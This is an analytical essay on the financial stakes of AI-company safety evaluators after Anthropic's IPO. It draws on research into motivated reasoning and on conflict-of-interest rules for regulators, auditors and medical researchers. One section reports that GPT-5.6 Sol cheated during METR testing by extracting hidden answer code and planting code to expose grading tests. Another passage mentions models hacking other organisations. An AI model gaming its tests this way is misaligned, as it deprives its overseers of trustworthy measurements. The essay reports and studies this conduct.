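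Anthropic's employees held $232 billion at the listing price, or about $44 million each on average. That total excludes the seven founders, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. It comes from 1.77 billion options and just over a billion restricted stock units held by other staff. Each founder holds between 230 million and 240 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion. If the total included those shares, everyone else would own only about $18 million on average.

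Most employees own much less than the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million and about 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. If so, slightly more than half of the staff hold over $10 million, and the median employee holds perhaps a quarter of the average.

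Hill used a model because the prospectus does not disclose individual holdings. Another firm, Sacra, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* notes that Sacra counted only vested equity, which probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates.

How much an evaluator could lose depends more on when they joined than on their job. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once they vested. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of that year, so more than four fifths of today's staff arrived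 later. Hill's chief executive thought that people who started early in very junior roles should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. A junior tester who joined in 2023 could therefore have far more to lose than a team head who joined later.

Employees would keep a growing part of these holdings even if they lost their jobs. At the end of September, options they could exercise accounted for about $73 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains, or 61%, up from 51% in June. An evaluator whose options have vested has less reason to fear dismissal, but she still loses money if the share price falls.

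OpenAI is unlisted and has not had to publish figures like these. It completed a $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?* By June 2026 its latest valuation was $730 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its plans to list. Its employees therefore have large gains on paper but no public market for their shares.

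Staff at Google DeepMind and in Meta's AI teams receive shares in a parent company that earns most of its money from advertising, so holding back one model should affect the share price less. Alphabet also has billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, a competitor, although the exact amount was not yet public when Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) appeared in June. If customers moved to Anthropic because Google DeepMind delayed a model, Alphabet would recover some of what it lost.

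### Calculating the expected loss

A simple formula combines the three factors:

expected loss = stake × fall in value if the company halts the model × change in the chance of a halt that the finding causes

An evaluator with $20 million in company shares would lose $6 million if halting a model cut their value by 30%, a figure assumed for this example. If her finding raises the chance that the company's leaders will halt the model from 20% to 30%, reporting it increases her expected loss by 10% of $6 million, or $600,000. If the leaders would do whatever she recommended, and would otherwise release the model, recommending a halt would cost her the full $6 million.

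The same calculation gives very different results for other holdings:

| Holding | Fall in value if halted | Expected loss if the finding adds 10 points to the chance of a halt | Loss if the finding alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in an AI company | 30% | $300,000 | $3 million |
| $20 million in an AI company | 30% | $600,000 | $6 million |
| $44 million in an AI company | 30% | $1.32 million | $13.2 million |
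| $2 million in a diversified parent | 3% | $6,000 | $60,000 |

The evaluator with $20 million would lose a hundred times as much as the one at the diversified parent, because her holding is ten times as large and its price would fall ten times as far. Working for a diversified company reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't always make it small. A long-serving researcher with $20 million of Alphabet shares could still lose $600,000 if her finding led to the halt.

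Even a loss of $600,000 over one finding is large. It equals eight or nine months' income at the mid-level pay estimate quoted earlier, $800,000 to $900,000 a year. Tax would reduce the loss, and it may matter little to someone with $20 million.

Sharing the decision among many evaluators reduces the loss each can expect from their own finding, because no single finding changes the outcome much. But if all the evaluators hold shares, they all have a reason to favor the company, and their biases won't cancel out.

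### Share prices around the 2026 halts

The formula assumes that a halt lowers the share price. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, expects Anthropic's stock price to react if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, according to WVXU's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Investors would then have reason to pressure the company.

Anthropic's shares rose the first time it announced a delay after its listing. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic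 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An employee who held $20 million in shares before the announcement would have gained more than $3 million that day.

That gain can't be credited to the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, and index funds had to buy the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, also mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement about encryption.

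Investors may also have known about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a postponement of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. If the delay lowered the company's value, the $83 listing price may already have reflected that. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but this is hard to establish, since the shares might have risen further without it.

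Anthropic's share price was also moving too much for anyone to isolate the effect of one announcement. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. During a wider sell-off of AI stocks, they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, about a third below that opening price, although Anthropic had not announced a new halt.

OpenAI has no daily share price, so outsiders could not see how investors reacted when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

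### Short delays, long stops and industry-wide stops

The 2026 cases were mostly short delays, which should cost a company less money than any other kind of halt. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before it went public. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly". He considered six weeks substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he had written that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

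Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, noted that Anthropic delayed Mythos when it believed it was ahead. A company already behind may find a similar delay harder to accept, and its evaluators may stand to lose more.

The shares could lose more than the 30% in the example if one company stopped training for a long time while its competitors continued. At the end of November, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its revenue over the previous year, which makes sense only if they expect it to keep growing fast. If it stopped for two years, customers would probably leave as its models fell behind. If the shares lost 70%, the evaluator with $20 million would lose $14 million.

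Amodei has asked for a law requiring AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own. A wait imposed on every company should cost Anthropic's shareholders less than an equally long one that Anthropic took alone, because competitors couldn't overtake it during the pause.

An industry-wide stop lasting years could still cost evaluators who hold equity a lot of money. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. But few findings would make such a stop much more likely, which limits the expected loss from any one finding.

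### The cost of releasing a harmful model

A halt can also save shareholders money. Suppose releasing a model might cause a disaster that would halve the share price, and a delay would prevent it but lower the price by 5%. A shareholder who cared only about money would want the delay if the chance of disaster was above 10%, since 10% of a 50% loss is 5%. If the delay would cost only 1%, she would want it if the chance was above 2%. A stake can therefore give an evaluator a reason to be careful when the delay would be short.

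But the risk at which a halt benefits shareholders may be higher than the risk at which safety requires one. In the earlier example, the company's rule was to hold back a model if there was more than a 5% chance that it could help someone cause mass deaths. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of such a disaster at 7%. She should recommend a halt, but if the delay would cut the share price by 5% and the disaster would cut it by half, her shares will on average do better if the company releases the model.

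The more a halt would cost the company, the more an evaluator who owns shares stands to gain from a release instead. If a halt would cut the company's value by 30%, the shares would be worth more on average after a release as long as the chance of disaster was below 30%, even if a disaster would make them worthless.

Events in 2026 suggest that investors may not punish a company much for smaller incidents, even ones that an evaluator ought to take seriously. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic still listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion two months later. A model that helped someone kill thousands of people would presumably do far more damage to the share price, so these incidents are a poor guide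 to how investors would react to a catastrophe.

### How selling restrictions prolong the exposure

Under Anthropic's staged lock-up, an evaluator with $20 million of vested shares could sell $2 million on the first trading day and another $7 million once the company publishes its 2026 results. She may sell the remaining $11 million (ignoring changes in the share price) only under a plan fixed in advance.

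Mint reported that employees will be able to set up such a plan only during a five-day window around the company's quarterly results. With the 60-day wait that applies to many of them, an evaluator who has just missed a window could wait about five months for her first sale.

These rules will affect staff during the current delay. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The 2026 results will probably come out after that, so an evaluator who sold everything she was allowed to on the first day would still have nine tenths of her vested shares when the company decides whether to extend the delay. She would also have any unvested shares, which she can't sell at all.

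Employees had few chances to sell before the listing either. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by each person who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone with large holdings could not have sold enough to reduce their potential loss by much.

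Being unable to sell does have one advantage. Harm from a released model may take months to appear, and an evaluator who still holds her shares will bear part of the cost. If she could sell soon after the release, she might profit from a favourable finding before anyone discovered that it was wrong.

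## How a financial stake affects judgement when evidence is unclear

An evaluator who would lose $600,000 if her company halted a model could let the money affect her report knowingly or unknowingly. She might deliberately shade the report, making it milder even though she believes the model is too dangerous to release. Or she might rationalise, sincerely coming to think the danger is smaller than the evidence suggests. A reader of the report could not tell which had happened, but shading and rationalisation distort different decisions.

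### Shading a report on purpose

Suppose that halting a safe model would cost C, and that releasing a dangerous one would do harm L, which a halt would avert. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a halt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and a release has an expected cost of p × L. A halt is the better choice when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times as large as C, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, the same limit as in the earlier examples.

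Now suppose that an unnecessary halt would also cost the evaluator money, and that she minds her own loss as much as all the other costs of halting put together. For her, C is 2 instead of 1, so her threshold rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%. She would pass a model that she thought had a 7% chance of being dangerous, knowing that the company's rule required a halt. At 4% she would have recommended release anyway, and at 12% she would recommend a halt in spite of the money. Her stake changes only the cases between 5% and 9.5%. (The formula charges her for a halt only if the model was safe, because her shares would probably have fallen anyway if the company had released a dangerous one.)

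This evaluator is very selfish. If she gave her own loss a tenth as much weight, her threshold would rise only to about 5.5%, and very few of her decisions would change. So if deliberate bias were the only worry, paying fairly decent people in shares would do little harm.

### How rationalisation changes the estimate

Rationalisation lowers p and leaves the threshold unchanged. Suppose the evaluator with the messy biology results thought before the tests that the model had a 3% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would be three times as likely as a safe one to produce those results. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her estimate should rise to about 8.5%, and she should recommend a halt. But if she accepts her colleague's objection about textbook material, she may decide that the results are only one and a half times as likely from a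 dangerous model as from a safe one. Her estimate then rises to only about 4.4%, so she recommends release while still following the 5% rule.

If a dangerous model were ten times as likely as a safe one to produce the results, her estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous should rise to about 24%. To get below 5%, she would have to treat the results as much weaker evidence than they are.

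The threat of punishment can deter someone from slanting a report on purpose, but it has much less effect on someone who believes she is following the rules. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) made this criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that raised the penalties for accounting fraud. They argued that such penalties assume people know how much their interests have biased them.

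### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists usually discuss rationalisation as motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can find one. But they don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they might have been able to defend the opposite conclusion just as well. For example, people who want to believe they will succeed academically may remember more of their past successes than their failures.

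Risk evaluators who hold equity want to be right, but they would also like their shares to rise. Most of the evidence that wanting to be right improves judgement comes from studies in which, as Kunda noted, the subjects had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another.

Kunda also described an objection critics had raised in the 1970s, that people may reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed, not because they want them to be true. An evaluator at an AI company, for example, may trust its models because she trusted the company before she joined, rather than because she owns shares in it. To separate the effect of a motive from that of earlier beliefs, researchers have to assign motives at random.

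### One lawsuit, read from two sides

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from a driver. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each had to guess how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. In one version, a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a dollar, according to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). The judge had awarded $30,560. Across the series of experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants', even though everyone had a reason to guess accurately.

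In a 1995 experiment, some of the students learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached agreement less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, their review of the series, that the bias came from evaluating information selectively. If so, the bias begins while people are reading the evidence. This is a problem for AI companies, because an evaluator who owns shares already knows it when she reads the test results.

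Having more material to interpret also seems to increase bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that extra background information made negotiators' views of a fair outcome more self-serving, and that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. A tester who holds equity and has thousands of pages of model output has many opportunities to favour the company in the same way.

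In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then looked for a way to reduce the bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating. Among the students who made no list, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did. Among those who made one, the gap was $4,676, small enough to be due to chance. Listing weaknesses also reduced the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

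Warning people about the bias had no effect in the group's earlier work. Students who heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues reported a similar blind spot in 2002. People they surveyed rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, and some insisted that their ratings were objective even after reading how bias could have affected those ratings. Warning evaluators about the influence of their shares is therefore unlikely to be enough.

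### Why vagueness makes it easier

Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, proposed that when the factors people think they should consider are vague, or elastic, they are influenced more by factors they want to consider but know they shouldn't. An evaluator who holds equity should consider the test results and not the share price, but when the results are vague, she can choose an estimate that suits her without ever treating the share price as a reason.

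Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and two co-authors studied a similar problem in financial advice in *Bribing the Self*. Advisers who learned which product would earn them a commission before judging the products gave more biased advice than those who learned it afterwards. According to an account from Carnegie Mellon University, advisers want to think of themselves as ethical but may deceive themselves to collect the commission. Saccardo suggested telling advisers about commissions later and leaving them less room for flexible judgement. A company could follow only the second suggestion with evaluators who already hold its shares, because they know about their stake before they start.

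### Does the money matter, or the role?

The valuation experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman come closest to an evaluator's position, because participants had to serve one side and also give an impartial opinion. The results complicate the case for paying evaluators in cash instead of equity.

The researchers put participants in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. The researchers asked them to be as impartial as possible and paid an extra $3 to agents whose estimates came within $3 million of an expert panel's. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

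The agents had some idea that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for more business from the client. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups. Even agents on a flat fee, who are in a similar position to evaluators paid in cash, gave valuations that favoured their client. This suggests that working for one side may be enough to bias people, and that changing how a company pays its evaluators may reduce bias less than supporters hope.

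But the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money. It split only 56 agents among six combinations of role and pay, with nine or ten in each. Agents on performance pay earned 50 cents for every $1 million the price moved in their client's favour, so a $4 million change earned them $2. Such small sums are a poor guide to what happens when someone could lose most of a year's income. Moore and colleagues also suggested that money may be easier to guard against than loyalty because it is an obvious motive. If they are right, equity is less insidious than many critics assume, though still not harmless.

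Friendship made no clear difference either. In another experiment with the same company, every agent received a flat fee, and some spent a few minutes getting to know their clients while others never met them. The agents again leaned towards their own side, and the two groups did not differ significantly. This gives little support to Thomas's view that social ties matter far more than equity, although a short chat is very different from years of working and living among colleagues.

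The agents were also overconfident. When they could bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% took the bet, but only 25% were close enough to win.

The same researchers tested 139 professional auditors with five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had reason to be careful, since their consent form's title mentioned auditor independence and bias, and their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had recently collapsed in a scandal. When they worked out the correct accounting themselves, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

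### Where AI evaluators have to choose

If unclear evidence leaves room for bias, it matters how much of an AI evaluation is left to the tester's choice. Testers must first decide how hard to try to draw out an ability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing only failures, while one who makes 60 has a 5% chance. A criminal who could try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. There is no statistical rule for when the tester should stop, so a tired tester who hopes the model will appear safe can justify stopping at 20. If the model succeeds on the third attempt, she may look much harder for a flaw in the test than she would have if it had failed.

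The researcher also decides which test runs to count. Suppose that 6 of 30 runs look alarming, a rate of 20%. A careful researcher might exclude four of the alarming runs because their questions resembled ones in a textbook, which would leave 2 of 26, or about 8%. She might instead keep those four and exclude ten harmless runs in which the software crashed, which would make the rate 6 of 20, or 30%.

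The evaluator then has to put the result into words. Evaluators sometimes write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, but nobody can rule one out completely. One evaluator might use the phrase when she thinks there is a 1% chance, and another might use it only at 20% or more. Someone who puts the chance at 4% could truthfully write either that she can't rule the ability out or that she found no strong evidence of it, though the first would probably worry an executive more.

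### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 test of an OpenAI model shows how much can depend on one such choice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure how long a model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

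The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR had to decide what to do with such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
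|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests |

Each treatment can be defended. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and breaking into a test's hidden files takes a kind of skill that safety testers care about. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though it sounds neutral. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

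METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators use some of their discretion when they write these, before anyone scores a run.

None of this is evidence that METR was biased. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, and it published the other figures and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion was reasonable, but it was a matter of judgement, and an evaluator who wanted a different answer could have given more weight to the higher figures.

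METR's results are sometimes more stable. METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk step beyond its predecessors and gave an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, though even there the top of the range was nearly five times the bottom.

### How far the experiments apply

No published experiment seems to have given AI evaluators the same ambiguous results while varying how much money they stood to lose. The argument that equity distorts their findings therefore rests on an analogy with research in which students argued over a motorcycle accident with a few dollars at stake.

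Autor's notes list inexperience, low stakes and demand effects as possible weaknesses of the lawsuit studies. A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. The original estimate of the effect may also have been too high. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory, learning one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was substantially smaller. Researchers still disagree about basic aspects of motivated reasoning, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews three of the field's open questions.

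Experience doesn't appear to remove the bias. Spamann (2024) notes in a review that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their side. But lawyers have some choice about whom they represent, so they may take cases they already believe in. People may likewise choose AI companies they already believe in.

An evaluator's job also differs from a lawyer's because the company asks her to be accurate rather than to win. This should reduce bias, but perhaps not enough. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), participants expected to help a judge draft an opinion, but their verdicts still leaned towards the roles the researchers had assigned them.

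The effect of much larger stakes is unclear. An evaluator facing an expected loss of $600,000 has 60,000 times as much at risk as a student playing for $10, so she might want the all-clear far more. She might also be so conscious of the money that she checks her work with unusual care, or leans towards a halt to prove that the money hasn't swayed her. Some evaluators will be biased towards a halt in any case, because they have built their careers on the belief that AI is dangerous. Removing their shares would leave that bias with less to offset it.

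Together, the experiments give good reason to expect that having a side biases honest people when evidence is vague. They give much weaker reason to think that the size of a financial stake matters, and almost no basis for estimating how many findings change because researchers hold equity.

### Norms, teams and rules

Professional norms work partly by making people want to be accurate. Kunda's review describes several experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their opinions to others. This expectation reduced bias only if they had it before they saw the evidence. Evaluators at Anthropic know from the start that colleagues will criticise their drafts, so this criticism should help more than a surprise review at the end.

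Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people's judgements also drift towards the known preferences of those who will hold them to account. An evaluator who expects tough questions from reviewers whose views she doesn't know has a reason to examine both sides. If she expects questions mainly from an executive who wants to launch the model soon, being accountable could make her less impartial.

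People notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, so teams can have colleagues check each other's work. A colleague might ask why four of the 30 biology runs are missing from a draft, but only if she has seen all 30. A team could also have each evaluator write down the best case against her own conclusion before she submits it, an exercise borrowed from the lawsuit experiment. That worked for students within half an hour, though nobody knows whether it would work for someone with $20 million in shares. If everyone on the team owns shares, they may all find the same weak argument persuasive.

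Rules that a company sets before testing, such as how many attempts to make and which runs to exclude, leave an evaluator fewer choices that a financial stake could influence. But whoever writes the rules may also own shares. METR already had a rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. That rule produced the least alarming of the three figures, and METR still had to decide whether to trust that figure.

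## How other professions treat people who judge risk and hold a stake

The experiments on motivated reasoning mostly involved students and small sums. Many professions have had to decide whether people who judge risks may profit from their conclusions, and researchers have studied people at work in a few of these professions. Outside assessors such as regulators and auditors generally may not own shares in the companies they assess, while employees who check their own company's risks can usually own its shares.

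### Public officials

Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part personally and substantially in a matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*, covers recommendations, advice and investigations as well as decisions. A federal scientist who owned shares in a company and assessed the safety of its product could therefore break the law even if her assessment was fair and somebody else made the decision.

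The law also counts some other people's interests as the official's own. An archived government summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, lists those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a job. If Karnofsky had been a federal official, his wife's shares would have counted as his. But the law applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016).

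An official with such an interest can stand aside from the matter (recusal), sell the shares, or ask for a waiver. Her agency may grant a waiver if it thinks the interest is too small to affect her work. An outside expert on an advisory committee may get one if the government's need for the expert outweighs the conflict. Agencies must release their waiver letters on request, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §208*. Regulations also exempt small holdings, and the limit for shares in a company directly involved in a matter has long been $15,000. The evaluator with $20 million in shares would hold more than 1,300 times that amount.

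Selling shares can mean a large tax bill, so US law lets officials postpone it. Under section 1043 of the tax code, an official can do this by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days (GovInfo, *§ 1043. Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, 2010). She needs a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before she sells (CustomsMobile, *§ 2634.1001*). If she bought shares for $100,000 and sold them for $1 million, she would normally owe $180,000 at a 20% tax rate. With a certificate, she can reinvest the full million and pay the tax when she sells the new investment. Employees of private companies don't qualify.

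Under section 208, an official may keep her shares if she avoids matters that affect them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, is stricter and forbids many of its employees to own certain shares, whatever they work on.

The NRC's six-page list of prohibited shares, updated in January 2025 (NRC, 2025), includes power companies, reactor makers, engineering firms and uranium miners, as well as large companies such as General Electric and Honeywell that do much other business. It also includes funds with at least a quarter of their assets in such companies. Covered employees, their spouses and their minor children may not own any amount of these securities, including bonds and options. A similar list for AI would presumably include chip makers, cloud providers and rival developers, whose shares Scholl wanted evaluators to sell if they could.

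The NRC has also had to decide whom the ban should cover. NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions* names all senior employees and lower-ranking staff with regulatory responsibilities. Another NRC document exempts most junior finance staff, but not the team that works on licence fees. It also exempts most part-time outside advisers, but not members of the committee that advises on reactor safety. Sorting people by their influence on decisions is evidently possible, although job titles probably change less often at a government agency than at an AI company.

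No published study seems to have tested whether the ban improves the NRC's decisions. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency set up the process to ensure public confidence that it acts impartially. A ban can serve that purpose even if shares would never have changed a decision. The ban therefore shows that the government thought the appearance of bias worth preventing, but not how much shares distort judgement.

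### Auditors of company accounts

A listed company must have an outside accounting firm check its accounts for investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does not consider the firm independent if it owns any shares in the company it audits. This rule also applies to everyone on the audit team, the people who supervise them, the other partners in the lead partner's office and the immediate families of all these people. Unlike section 208, the conflict-of-interest law for US federal employees, the SEC rule has no exemption for small direct holdings.

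A large firm with thousands of clients struggled to follow the rule. In January 2000 an SEC-ordered investigation found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, and about half of the firm's US partners had admitted at least one. Later that year the SEC narrowed the ban to cover fewer people who had nothing to do with a client's audit.

The ban's effect is hard to measure because so few auditors lawfully own shares in their clients that researchers have no comparison group. The ban also leaves a larger financial tie in place, since the company still pays the audit firm and can replace it. In the study by Moore and colleagues, merely imagining that a company had hired them biased auditors in its favour.

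### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best field evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors must have skipped some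 of the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing their visits.
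4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the engineers' closely. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others received 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

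Under the new system, such false readings fell by about 80%. The improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened to close plants it found more than ten times over the limit or had their power disconnected, but rarely did either to plants only slightly over. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive.

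The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing numbers. They also warned that the results might fade over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

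An AI company's own evaluators resemble the auditors under the old system, because the company they judge selects and pays them. But the auditors did not own shares in the plants, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of equity. Many of the auditors were also cheating on purpose, on measurements that another engineer could repeat. An evaluator who had rationalised a favourable judgement would be much harder to catch.

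Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the study, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In 2025, India's government introduced national rules for environmental audits that bar auditors from projects in which they have a financial interest. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that projects will be assigned at random. But according to Mongabay India, companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave payment to future guidelines. The experiment did not study financial interests of the kind the rules ban. It studied what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, which the rules don't settle.

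### Medical researchers and drug advisers

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a rare liver disease, and the trial was meant to test the treatment's safety, not to cure him. James Wilson, who headed the university's gene-therapy institute, had founded a company that helped fund it, and both he and the university owned shares in the company. Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients.

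Wilson denied that money had influenced him. We can't tell from the case whether it did, but the case still changed the rules. In 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy declared that researchers who select patients, obtain their consent or manage their treatment should not own equity in the company sponsoring the trial. The following year, the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended that universities bar anyone with a significant financial interest from conducting research on people, unless there were compelling reasons for an exception. The FDA does not ban such holdings, but companies must tell it when an investigator owns more than $50,000 of shares in a publicly traded sponsor.

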